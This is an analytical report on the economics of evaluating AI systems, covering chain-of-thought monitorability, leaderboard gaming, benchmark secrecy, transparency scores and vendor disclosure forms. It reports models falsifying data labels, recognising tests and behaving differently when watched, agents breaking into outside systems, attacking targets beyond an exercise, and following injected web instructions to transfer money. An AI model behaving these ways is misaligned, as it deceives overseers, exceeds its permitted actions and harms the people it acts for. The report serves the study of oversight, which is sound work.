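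Frequent updates raise the cost of evaluation. Without replacements, American voting equipment will be 9.3 years old on average by the next presidential election, according to NPR's *Replacing aging U.S. voting equipment will take years and billions of dollars* (2026). By contrast, Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. In the earlier example with attentive buyers, 80% of vendors sought evaluation when it cost 10 per licence. If vendors replaced their models three times during a licence and each of the four versions needed a full evaluation at that price, the cost would rise to 40 and only 20% would seek it. Retesting only what had changed would cost less, but an evaluator would need to know what that was. Updates also let a software vendor repair every copy at once, whereas Ford could strengthen next year's trucks but not the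 ones already on the road.

Like AI today, cars had no agreed test when the institute began with a single frontal crash test, and it added others over two decades. Health-record software had detailed official criteria, but they did not stop eClinicalWorks. The crash testers had a national record of road deaths, which anyone could use to check whether cars with good ratings were safer. An employer choosing software to rank job applicants has no such record for the applicants it turned away.

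## Readable reasoning: a design choice that helps evaluators and can cost performance

An evaluator who has only the employer's log of applications and ranks must guess the reasons for the ranking. Many recent AI models produce a chain of thought, the text a model writes while working on a problem, before it answers. Suppose the hiring software runs on such a model and ranks an applicant 40th out of 50. A black-box test that varies names and ages will not show that the model marks people down for a year spent caring for a parent, because evaluators can only test details they think of. If the chain of thought includes the words "career gap, may lack commitment", the evaluator learns of the problem from one application and can test for it in others.

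Reasoning can also help evaluators tell a mistake from deliberate misbehavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, explains that when a model does badly on a test, its actions alone may not show whether it lacked the ability or held back. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside investigation, wrote that it would have been greatly hampered without the agents' chains of thought.

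### Why the reasoning is readable at all

In the joint position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations make the case for reading chains of thought (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). Their argument starts from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. For each new token (a word or part of one), information moves up through a fixed number of layers and cannot move back down. To use a late layer's result in an early layer, the model has to write a token and then read it. A long enough calculation therefore has to pass through the text, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. People can usually follow the text because the models first learned from human writing. Models also often write out their reasoning on easier problems that they could solve without doing so.

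The chain of thought may still leave out reasoning that mattered, which limits what an evaluator can conclude when it looks clean. Omissions are less of a problem when it looks suspicious. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a chain of thought can be useful evidence even if it does not faithfully explain how the model reached its answer. The remark about a career gap, for example, gives the evaluator something to test, whatever else affected the rank.

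Developers can lose this readability through ordinary product decisions. Korbak and colleagues list several, including much more training that rewards correct answers however the model reaches them, rewards for shorter reasoning, and grading the reasoning itself for style or inoffensiveness. New designs could also let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Most of these changes could make a model cheaper or more capable, so developers who keep the reasoning readable may have to give up some of those gains. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure readability, publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding what to release. If readability fell late in training, for example, a developer might release an earlier version of the model.

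### How OpenAI measured it

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The monitor is usually another AI model. A better monitor can raise a model's monitorability score even if the model hasn't changed, so a fair comparison of two models needs the same monitor for both.

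OpenAI built 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In some, the testers change the model's environment, for instance by adding a hint to a question, and the monitor must determine whether the hint influenced the answer. Others use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs certain theorems, and the monitor must identify which solution the model used. In the rest, the monitor predicts something the testers can check separately, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

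The score, g-mean², multiplies the share of true cases the monitor catches by the share of other cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the answers influenced by a hint and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every answer catches all the true cases but clears none of the others, so it scores 0.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Results were very poor on one task about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI tracked monitorability over two of its large training runs and found no material loss, though it acknowledged that two runs are few and that larger ones might reduce monitorability.

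Other developers can now run much of the same suite because OpenAI has released datasets and code, although some of the tests rely on private data. OpenAI has also added results to the system cards of several older models. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a cheaper check, in which any capable language model uses a standard prompt to rate a chain of thought for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer). An outside evaluator with a small budget could afford this check, provided the developer shares the reasoning.

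### What it would take to repay the cost

OpenAI trained a family of models of different sizes, the largest with about 100 times the initial training computation of the smallest, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor because more of its work appeared in the text. But it needed more computation to run and was sometimes slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks the monitorability tax. It gave no single percentage for the tax, trained each model only once, and measured capability only in mathematics, science and coding. It also left out the extra time customers would wait.

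A hypothetical developer charges $1 per task and spends 40 cents of it on computation. At the price of $40 per million output tokens in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, $1 would buy 25,000 tokens. A more readable model needs 30% more computation for the same result, which raises the developer's computation cost to 52 cents per task. The developer can recover the extra 12 cents by raising its price 12%, if no customers leave. If it keeps the price at $1, its margin falls from 60 cents to 48, and it has to sell 25% more tasks to earn as much as before (60/48 = 1.25).

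The same tax does more damage when computation takes up more of the price:

| Extra computation | Price rise needed (computation costs 40 cents) | Or extra sales needed | Price rise needed (computation costs 70 cents) | Or extra sales needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 7% | 7% | 30% |
| 30% | 12% | 25% | 21% | 233% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 35% | No amount is enough |

Suppose computation costs 40 cents per dollar of sales, the tax is 30%, and a quarter of sales go to customers who care about readability. If the developer runs one model at one price for everyone, all the extra sales have to come from those customers, who must double their purchases to offset the tax. If it sells the readable model as a separate option, the tax applies only to their tasks, and a 12% premium from them covers it.

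Developers already charge extra for speed. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 in a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the standard price. That premium is far larger than 12%, but customers notice speed at once, while they can notice readability only if they see the reasoning.

The table also leaves out the resources needed to read a model's reasoning. OpenAI monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, at a "significant compute cost", according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

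### What developers reported in late 2026

OpenAI reported a substantial loss of monitorability in a finished product nine months after finding no material loss in its training runs. The product, GPT-6 Astra, was released in September 2026. Its chain of thought was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared long chains of thought of equal length, but OpenAI still found a loss on some tests. In one set of health questions, material added by the testers shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its reasoning appeared unrelated to that material.

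Astra's actions and final answers were easier to monitor than Sol's, which partly made up for this. Even so, a monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions generally did worse with Astra. The newer model can also do much more without writing any reasoning. Results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may be about ten times longer than before.

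It is unclear how far OpenAI chose this outcome. The company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it. According to Infobae, The Information reported that OpenAI had developed Astra partly with a technique that raises capability but hides more of the reasoning, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called that report confused. Forkast reports that Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, has warned that scaling up opaque recurrence, in which a model repeats internal steps without writing them down, could destroy monitorability. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over how its chain of thought reads, but that statement does not address why Astra writes less.

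In November OpenAI reported that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even harder to monitor through its chain of thought in some tests, according to extracts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. OpenAI advertised the model as giving better results with fewer output tokens, including 22% fewer on its own set of professional tasks. Using fewer tokens makes the product cheaper and quicker for customers, but if part of the saving comes from shorter reasoning, it also leaves evaluators with less to read.

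### Models that recognise a test

Chains of thought can also reveal that a model suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested a near-final version of Astra for three days and could read its reasoning on two of those days. At high reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's share was 50.6%.

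Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra recognised so many of the tests and there was so little time for testing. In one simulated research task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in only 17 of 10,000, a rate about 200 times lower, which would otherwise suggest that Astra was far more honest.

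Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises half of its tests. An evaluator will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. If the model always mentions its suspicion in the chain of thought, the evaluator can exclude those runs and recover the 2% rate. OpenAI tried a similar correction on simulated coding work. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. Across all tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Among tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, it received about 57% fewer, so the test awareness visible in its reasoning did not explain why Astra received fewer flags.

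The correction does not work when a model recognises a test but does not write that it has. In June 2026 Anthropic reported significant test recognition in Claude Mythos 5, which the model did not always put into words. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity could largely be used to distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour were only modest so far. In November the company reported that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic said that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

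Recognizing a test can make a model look worse as well as better. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated security exercises without saying whether the internet was off limits. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. But its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, so the institute could not yet tell whether the model would also attack real targets.

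A seller can therefore get a misleading score without cheating. Random questions would have exposed the shortcut eClinicalWorks allegedly took, but a model may detect that a question is part of a test even if it has never seen that question before, so the test also has to resemble ordinary work.

### Why outsiders get summaries

When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the chain of thought, written by a second model. Landymore recounts in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* that the company warned some users who asked about the original text that they could lose access. PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'* quotes OpenAI's stated reasons for hiding the text, which were user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning.

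The monitoring argument has merit. A company that shows customers every line of reasoning has to worry about embarrassing or legally risky remarks, and may train the model to produce presentable rather than informative text. Korbak and colleagues raise the same concern, and therefore make no recommendation for or against showing the chain of thought to users.

The competitive argument concerns distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI trained copies of the same model either on a stronger model's exact reasoning or on the summaries and other content that users normally see. After the first round of training, the copies trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan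 copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that after a further round, they stayed ahead only with the most computation OpenAI tried, while the copies trained on summaries did better with less. Exact reasoning therefore helped copiers only in some conditions, and the evidence comes from a company with a commercial interest in hiding that reasoning.

Developers take the threat seriously. Anthropic said new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning that copiers extracted from its models by a factor of 10 to 100, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The accusations in the article's title rest largely on anonymous sources.

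Evaluators who see only a summary can't measure the readability of the reasoning for themselves. A fluent summary might hide a muddled chain of thought or leave out the one sentence about the career gap. OpenAI faced this limit too when it compared its models with other companies' in 2025, and it used ones that gave access to the full chain of thought: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek model and Kimi K2 Thinking. Apollo had never had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's test recognition with that of GPT-5.5. Developers can show raw reasoning to chosen evaluators under agreed terms, but other researchers and most customers have to work with the summary.

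A company can decide for each product whether to hide the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the full chain of thought among the features of two models whose weights anyone can download.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Evaluators might depend less on what a model writes if they could read its internal activity directly. Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, aims to make this possible. Anthropic's researchers used it to examine cases where Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Their analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive.

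In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his team would shift from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Complete explanations had proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translations in production, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A Google DeepMind team had made a similar change a year earlier. In support of that change, Nanda (2025) cited in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's ability to recognise tests, where a simple way of adjusting internal activity had worked better than complex methods.

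Good translations of a model's internal activity could reduce the monitorability tax, since a developer could let its model reason briefly and still find out what it was doing. They would help outsiders less, because reading internal activity requires white-box access, which developers of closed models guard even more closely than chains of thought. An evaluator would also need a way to check the translation, because a fluent mistranslation would be as misleading as a fluent summary.

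### Whether buyers will pay

OpenAI hoped Astra's speed and versatility would attract business customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*, and announced the same day that the model's reasoning would be harder for people to evaluate. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic advertised prices for input and output text and, at Anthropic, extra speed. Neither listed a separate price for readable reasoning, though a bank or a government may have negotiated access to it in a private contract. Some customers have said they want it. Simon Willison, a developer who builds software on language models, objected to OpenAI's summaries in 2024 and called hidden reasoning a big step backwards.

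Competition gives developers good reasons to let readability decline. Customers pay for every token and can compare prices, speed and benchmark scores, but they cannot easily compare chains of thought they never see. A developer that accepts the monitorability tax may therefore lose sales to one that does not. The Astra models fit this account but do not prove it, because OpenAI is still investigating why Astra gained so much control over its chain of thought.

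But readable reasoning helps customers find faults. Korbak and colleagues describe models that followed malicious instructions on a web page and wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A company whose agent had paid a fraudster would find the cause in minutes. A customer with 100,000 tasks a month would pay an extra $12,000 at the hypothetical developer's premium of 12 cents a task. To justify that, the readable model would have to save 120 hours of engineers' time a month, at $100 an hour, or prevent $12,000 in losses. That seems plausible for a firm whose agents handle payments, but unlikely for one that uses the model to draft emails.

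When the developer shows customers only summaries of a model's reasoning, it keeps most of this benefit for itself. OpenAI has been willing to give something up for it. In August 2026 it said it was pausing some model development, partly to make sure it could monitor the models. Two months later it released GPT-6.2 Astra. In Astra's system card, it promised not to accept further losses beyond a limit without new ways to demonstrate that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it did not publish the limit.

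## Public leaderboards and transparency scores: whether users reward evaluation

Customers can look up a model's rank even if they never see its reasoning. The best-known ranking is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer.

Developers give up very little to take part in Arena. Its voters judge only the answers, so a company can keep its model's weights, training data and reasoning secret and still come first. Participation is wide, as the disclosure model would predict when developers lose little by disclosing. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, collected Arena ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations. Arena can therefore help show whether users follow test results,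 but it is weaker evidence on whether they would pay for a system that is easier to test.

### From votes to sales

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and allows for the strength of its opponents. Leaving ties aside, a model with rating A beats a model with rating B with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

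A 17-point lead on Arena means winning 52% of votes, and a 150-point lead means winning 70%. Small leads matter commercially because companies advertise their rank. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

Arena has profited from this attention. In September 2025 it began selling detailed performance analysis to AI developers and other businesses, and by June 2026 its sales were running at $100 million a year. Developers therefore buy outside evaluation even when nobody requires it, though part of what they buy is help improving their products. Arena's chief executive told TechCrunch that it competes for the same money as the firms that supply human feedback for training. Arena's *$100M in eight months* describes the platform as independent, but its income comes partly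 from companies it ranks, much as bond-rating agencies' income does.

To see whether users follow the rankings, Raman and colleagues compared Arena's ratings with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Between January 2025 and September 2026, models within 150 points of Arena's leader accounted for 70% of the tokens in the matched data. That band is wide, since a model at the bottom of it loses 70% of its contests with the leader. Users may also have found the good models by trying them rather than by consulting the rankings. Raman and colleagues claim no causal effect, and they note that OpenRouter carries only some of the world's AI use and picks the model automatically for some customers. The comparison also lacks anything like the changes in award criteria that let researchers isolate the effect of a crash-test badge.

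The gap between Arena's top model and its tenth also shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth shrank by 66%. A bank that prefers a better-tested model now gives up less quality than it would have two years ago. This should help vendors whose systems are easier to evaluate, provided the bank can tell which systems those are.

### Many tries, one published score

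A company can improve its rank by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of two million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested several versions privately and could withhold disappointing results. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories in that period.

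Choosing the best of several scores can inflate a rating even when every version is the same. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error on those scores imply a standard error of about 10 points. If a company entered 27 identical copies with that much noise in each score, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

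Developers can gain more from testing several versions of a model when the versions differ. Two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage, but their figures conflict. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing twenty.

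Arena replied that the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed. By its analysis, 50 private tests with 3,000 votes raise a score by only about 11 points, and the advantage fades as new users vote. Arena also argued that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, so they didn't show a real difference. That is true, but a company that publishes only the higher score still gains four places from noise.

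New votes eventually remove the error due to luck. If a model's score is 20 points too high after 2,000 votes, the expected error falls to 10 points after 4,000 votes and to 2 points after 20,000. But companies announce their ranks at launch, when the error is largest. Arena proposed to label a score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. A developer that tested ten identical copies would avoid the label and still get a boost of about 15 points, three quarters of what it would get from testing 27.

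Arena also said that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, under a policy published in March 2024, and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. Customers do benefit if the company releases the best of its 27 versions, but they don't benefit from secrecy about the other scores. Willison, the developer who had objected to OpenAI's hidden reasoning, complained that Arena's first response ignored the unpublished scores, from which the public would have learned how well each company was doing at building useful models.

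Private testing also gives a company more of the voters' requests to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data. When they trained models on different mixtures of data, raising the share from Arena from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a benchmark made from Arena requests, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues in effect reply that the two rankings have a correlation of 98.6%, but a correlation across ordinary models does not guarantee that a model trained for one would gain as much on the other.

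Both sides have a stake in the dispute. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Cohere, which competes on Arena and makes the Aya models. Arena sells services to the developers it was accused of favouring.

Some first-place rankings mean very little even when nobody games them. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that when researchers at MIT and IBM removed two of 57,477 votes, a different version of GPT-4 took the top spot. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 standard benchmarks and could not separate the leader from at least one other model on 12 of them. On seven, correcting for luck lowered the winner's score by more than a percentage point. A buyer who picks the top model is often choosing among models whose scores can't be reliably separated, and could break the tie with evidence about how each one fails.

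### What happens when the questions are secret

Evaluators can make it harder for developers to design for the test by keeping the questions secret. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues illustrate the need with GPT-4, which solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest and none of ten recent ones. They recommend secret questions with a public design, as in American college admission tests, so that outsiders can judge what a test measures without seeing the questions. Esposito and Zhang also favour open procedures and protected questions. Secrecy is harder to keep with AI than with students, because an evaluator who tests a closed model through its developer's service has to send the developer every question.

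*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated market, built at Stanford, to explore the effects of withholding questions. Six AI companies compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds, and by the end 13 benchmarks score their models. Investors, a regulator and the press react to what happens. In the main runs, language models make decisions for the companies, investors and regulator, while the customers follow fixed rules.

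Every simulated model has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic skill. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these abilities, plus noise. A customer's satisfaction is also a weighted average, but its weights reflect the customer's needs. Companies never see a benchmark's true weights, but they can infer much about them from how their scores change. Scores and satisfaction diverge if benchmarks and customers weight the abilities differently and companies learn that investing for the benchmark raises their scores faster than investing for customers.

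Take a simplified model with only two abilities, 0.8 for reasoning and 0.5 for communication. The benchmark gives reasoning 70% of the weight, and customers give it 40%. The score is 0.71 and satisfaction is 0.62, a gap of 0.09. The company can afford to improve one ability by 0.1:

| Investment | Score | Satisfaction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Better reasoning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
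| Better communication | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

A company that wants to climb the leaderboard chooses reasoning, although its customers would rather have better communication.

In the simulation, the secret questions weight the abilities slightly differently from the published ones. This difference represents several real effects, including companies having trained on the published questions, and it shifts some credit away from the ability the benchmark mainly measures. If the secret questions in the two-ability example weighted reasoning and communication equally, the score would fall from 0.71 to 0.65 and the gap from 0.09 to 0.03. When Dave and colleagues replaced public benchmarks with entirely secret ones, the gap narrowed on 10 of the 13.

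The gap widened on the tests of instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The clinical test mainly measures knowledge, which the companies had neglected because the benchmarks as a whole gave more weight to reasoning. Its secret version shifted some weight from knowledge to reasoning, so the models scored higher on a medical test without knowing any more medicine. When the secret questions kept the public weights, each benchmark's gap widened in 40–70% of runs, roughly what chance would produce, so secrecy alone did not cause this pattern.

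Narrowing the gaps did not make customers happier. In runs where the companies followed simple rules, the change in scoring accounted for 93–96% of the change in the gap, and the models' abilities did not measurably change on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. Secret questions mostly corrected the scores without changing the products. The simulation did not test companies that deliberately pursued the hidden weights, and they might behave differently.

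Dave and colleagues offer their results as a source of hypotheses to test and do not claim to predict any real market. They chose the benchmark weights themselves, and four of the 13 results reverse if the only customers are those who care most about safety. The simulation also leaves out business buyers who run their own trials. Its customers take leaderboards into account because its rules require it, so it cannot show whether real customers reward evaluation.

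### Who discloses the most

Arena compares models' answers and gives companies no credit for explaining how they built and tested those models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) does score companies on this kind of disclosure. It rated 13 companies on 100 indicators: 34 on the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six.

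Some of the indicators bear directly on how easily outsiders can evaluate a model. They cover whether outsiders can rerun the company's tests, whether the company publishes a log of changes to the model, and its policy on suing researchers who act in good faith. Others, such as water use and the organisation chart, do not. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so buyers cannot rule out contamination.

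| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each. The overall average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the fall may have come from the researchers making the criteria for several indicators stricter. But some companies also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs had disclosed the computation, energy use and carbon emissions of its 2024 model but did not do so in 2025, although its total score was still among the top three.

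The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. OpenAI, Google and Meta, whose products reach far more people, are in the middle. Among companies that release their models' weights, IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models have had much more influence, average 30. Companies have not needed high transparency to gain a large market share.

Business customers may nonetheless be rewarding disclosure. Wan and colleagues class four of the 13 companies as focused on businesses, and those four are the three top scorers and Amazon. If scores were unrelated to a company's customers, the chance that the top three would all come from those four would be 4 in 286, or 1.4%. This figure overstates the evidence, because Wan and colleagues also compared companies by openness, country and membership of industry groups, and with enough comparisons one is likely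 to look striking by chance. It is also a correlation among very few firms. IBM may disclose so much because its customers ask for it, or because a company with a smaller share of the AI market needs to set itself apart.

Five of the middle-scoring companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but see little to gain from a high one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences between companies mainly to their individual priorities rather than to industry-wide incentives. If so, a company can stop disclosing when its priorities change without much commercial penalty. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year and Mistral's by 37.

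### What people tell pollsters and what they use

Most Americans support independent checks on AI when pollsters ask. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) reports that in a 2026 poll that Quinnipiac University commissioned and ran itself, 86% favoured requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. A 2025 poll for Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organizations (bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems), found that 67% had a positive impression of the idea and 70% thought it an important first step. The Quinnipiac result carries more weight because the question mentioned slower development and the university had no stake in the answer comparable to Fathom's.

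People have adopted AI without waiting for the standards they say they want. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that AI gained 1.2 billion consumer users in three years, and the average transparency score fell in the third year. But people can consistently support a rule while using an unchecked product. A student who gives up her chatbot loses its help with her essay and doesn't change how the company tests its models, whereas a rule would bind every company at once. The Quinnipiac question also asked about slower development rather than a higher price, so a person who accepts the delay might still refuse to pay an extra $3 a month.

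The student also has little to help her choose. The Transparency Index gives her 100 indicators, but car buyers responded to a badge and seemed to ignore the detailed scores behind it. A certification label might serve as a badge for AI. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, accuracy figures steered people away from bad systems, but those figures were true by design and cost the sellers nothing, so the result is only a rough guide to how well a label would work.

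For a vendor, the share of customers who act on an evaluation matters more than the share who approve of it. In the earlier example of vendors selling ranking software, where evaluation costs 10 per licence, suppose that the 86% who support independent standards also read evaluations and based what they paid on the results. About 77% of vendors would then have their products evaluated, but none would if only one customer in ten used evaluations this way.

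## The GovAI Coalition FactSheet: voluntary disclosure by vendors to US local governments

Cities and counties can reward vendors for answering questions about their products more easily than most consumers can, because they can ask before they buy and share the answers with one another. In 2023, San José, California, asked companies about privacy and data use in their products and found them hesitant to reply. Staff in other governments had the same problem, according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*. About 50 agencies met that November and formed the coalition, which writes policies, contract terms and forms that any government can copy. By April 2026 it had more than 3,000 members in over 900 agencies, according to Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*.

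### A nutrition label for AI

The coalition's AI FactSheet is a form that vendors fill in about a product they want to sell to governments. The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) likens it to the nutrition facts on packaged food. The original template, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, has 23 fields. Among other things, vendors have to say what data they used to train and test the system, how well it performs and on what measures, and when it performs badly. They also have to say whether customers can stay on an older version of the model, and whether anyone has studied the system's accuracy or bias. Full answers would save an outside evaluator a lot of work.

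Completed forms go into a registry, where agencies were meant to compare vendors. The coalition aimed to have 100 forms by September 2024 and 200 by March 2025. Its slides from August 2025 give the number as "50+" (GovAI Coalition, 2025). Other vendors may have sent the form directly to a city that asked for it, since some governments, such as Sacramento County, use their own copies.

Vendors that join the registry pledge to complete the form and keep it up to date. The coalition mainly checks that they have filled in every field and leaves each government to judge whether the answers are accurate or useful.

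### What 39 vendors disclosed

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers independently scored the forms with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They gave an answer 1 if it had little or no relevant information, 2 if it was partial and 3 if it was specific.

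Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score of 3. On training data, seven scored 3, ten scored 2 and 22 scored 1. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data with "proprietary methods". Another said it had used "tens of thousands of images" but not what the images showed.

Answers about performance were worse. More than half of the vendors got the lowest score, though the paper counts 22 with that score on evaluation in one passage and, in another, 21 that scored 1 because they reported no performance results. Of those 21, 18 mentioned some measure of performance but gave no figure for it. No vendor scored 3 on performance metrics, which required describing its method and results, who did the testing, and when it retests. One chatbot vendor scored 2 for reporting that 79.5% of answers were correct and to the point, against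 a target of 90%. A city can do little with that number without knowing the questions, because a poor chatbot can outscore a good one if its questions are easier.

None of the vendors reported results on a publicly available dataset, so no agency could have compared two products on the same test. The coalition had shown vendors how to report such results. Its template includes a sample form, adapted from one by IBM, in which an invented company reports three scores on AudioSet, a collection of sound clips from Google.

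These vendors all volunteered to fill in the form, and companies that didn't may be even less forthcoming. The scores also measure how much a vendor wrote, so a specific but false answer could still score well. Kuehnert and colleagues partnered with the coalition's leaders, so the low marks are unlikely to come from hostility to the form.

### Why vendors wrote so little

Many vendors treated the FactSheet as an advertisement, understandably, since the registry is also a catalogue. One told the interviewers that it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. When asked about performance, a vendor of report-writing software claimed that its product cut writing time by 70 to 90 percent. That figure matters to a city manager, but it doesn't measure how often the reports are wrong. Some buyers wanted this sort of answer. A finance specialist at one city cared only about whether the AI solved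 the problem, not how it worked.

Vendors also worried that competitors would read what they wrote. Even a form kept out of the public registry may be released through a public records request, which especially worried small companies with little legal help. They wanted to protect their methods, such as the instructions they give a model or the way they adapt it to a task. This is a good reason to leave out technical details but a weaker reason to leave out an error rate. A competitor could learn almost nothing from an error rate about how to build the product, though it could use a bad one to win sales.

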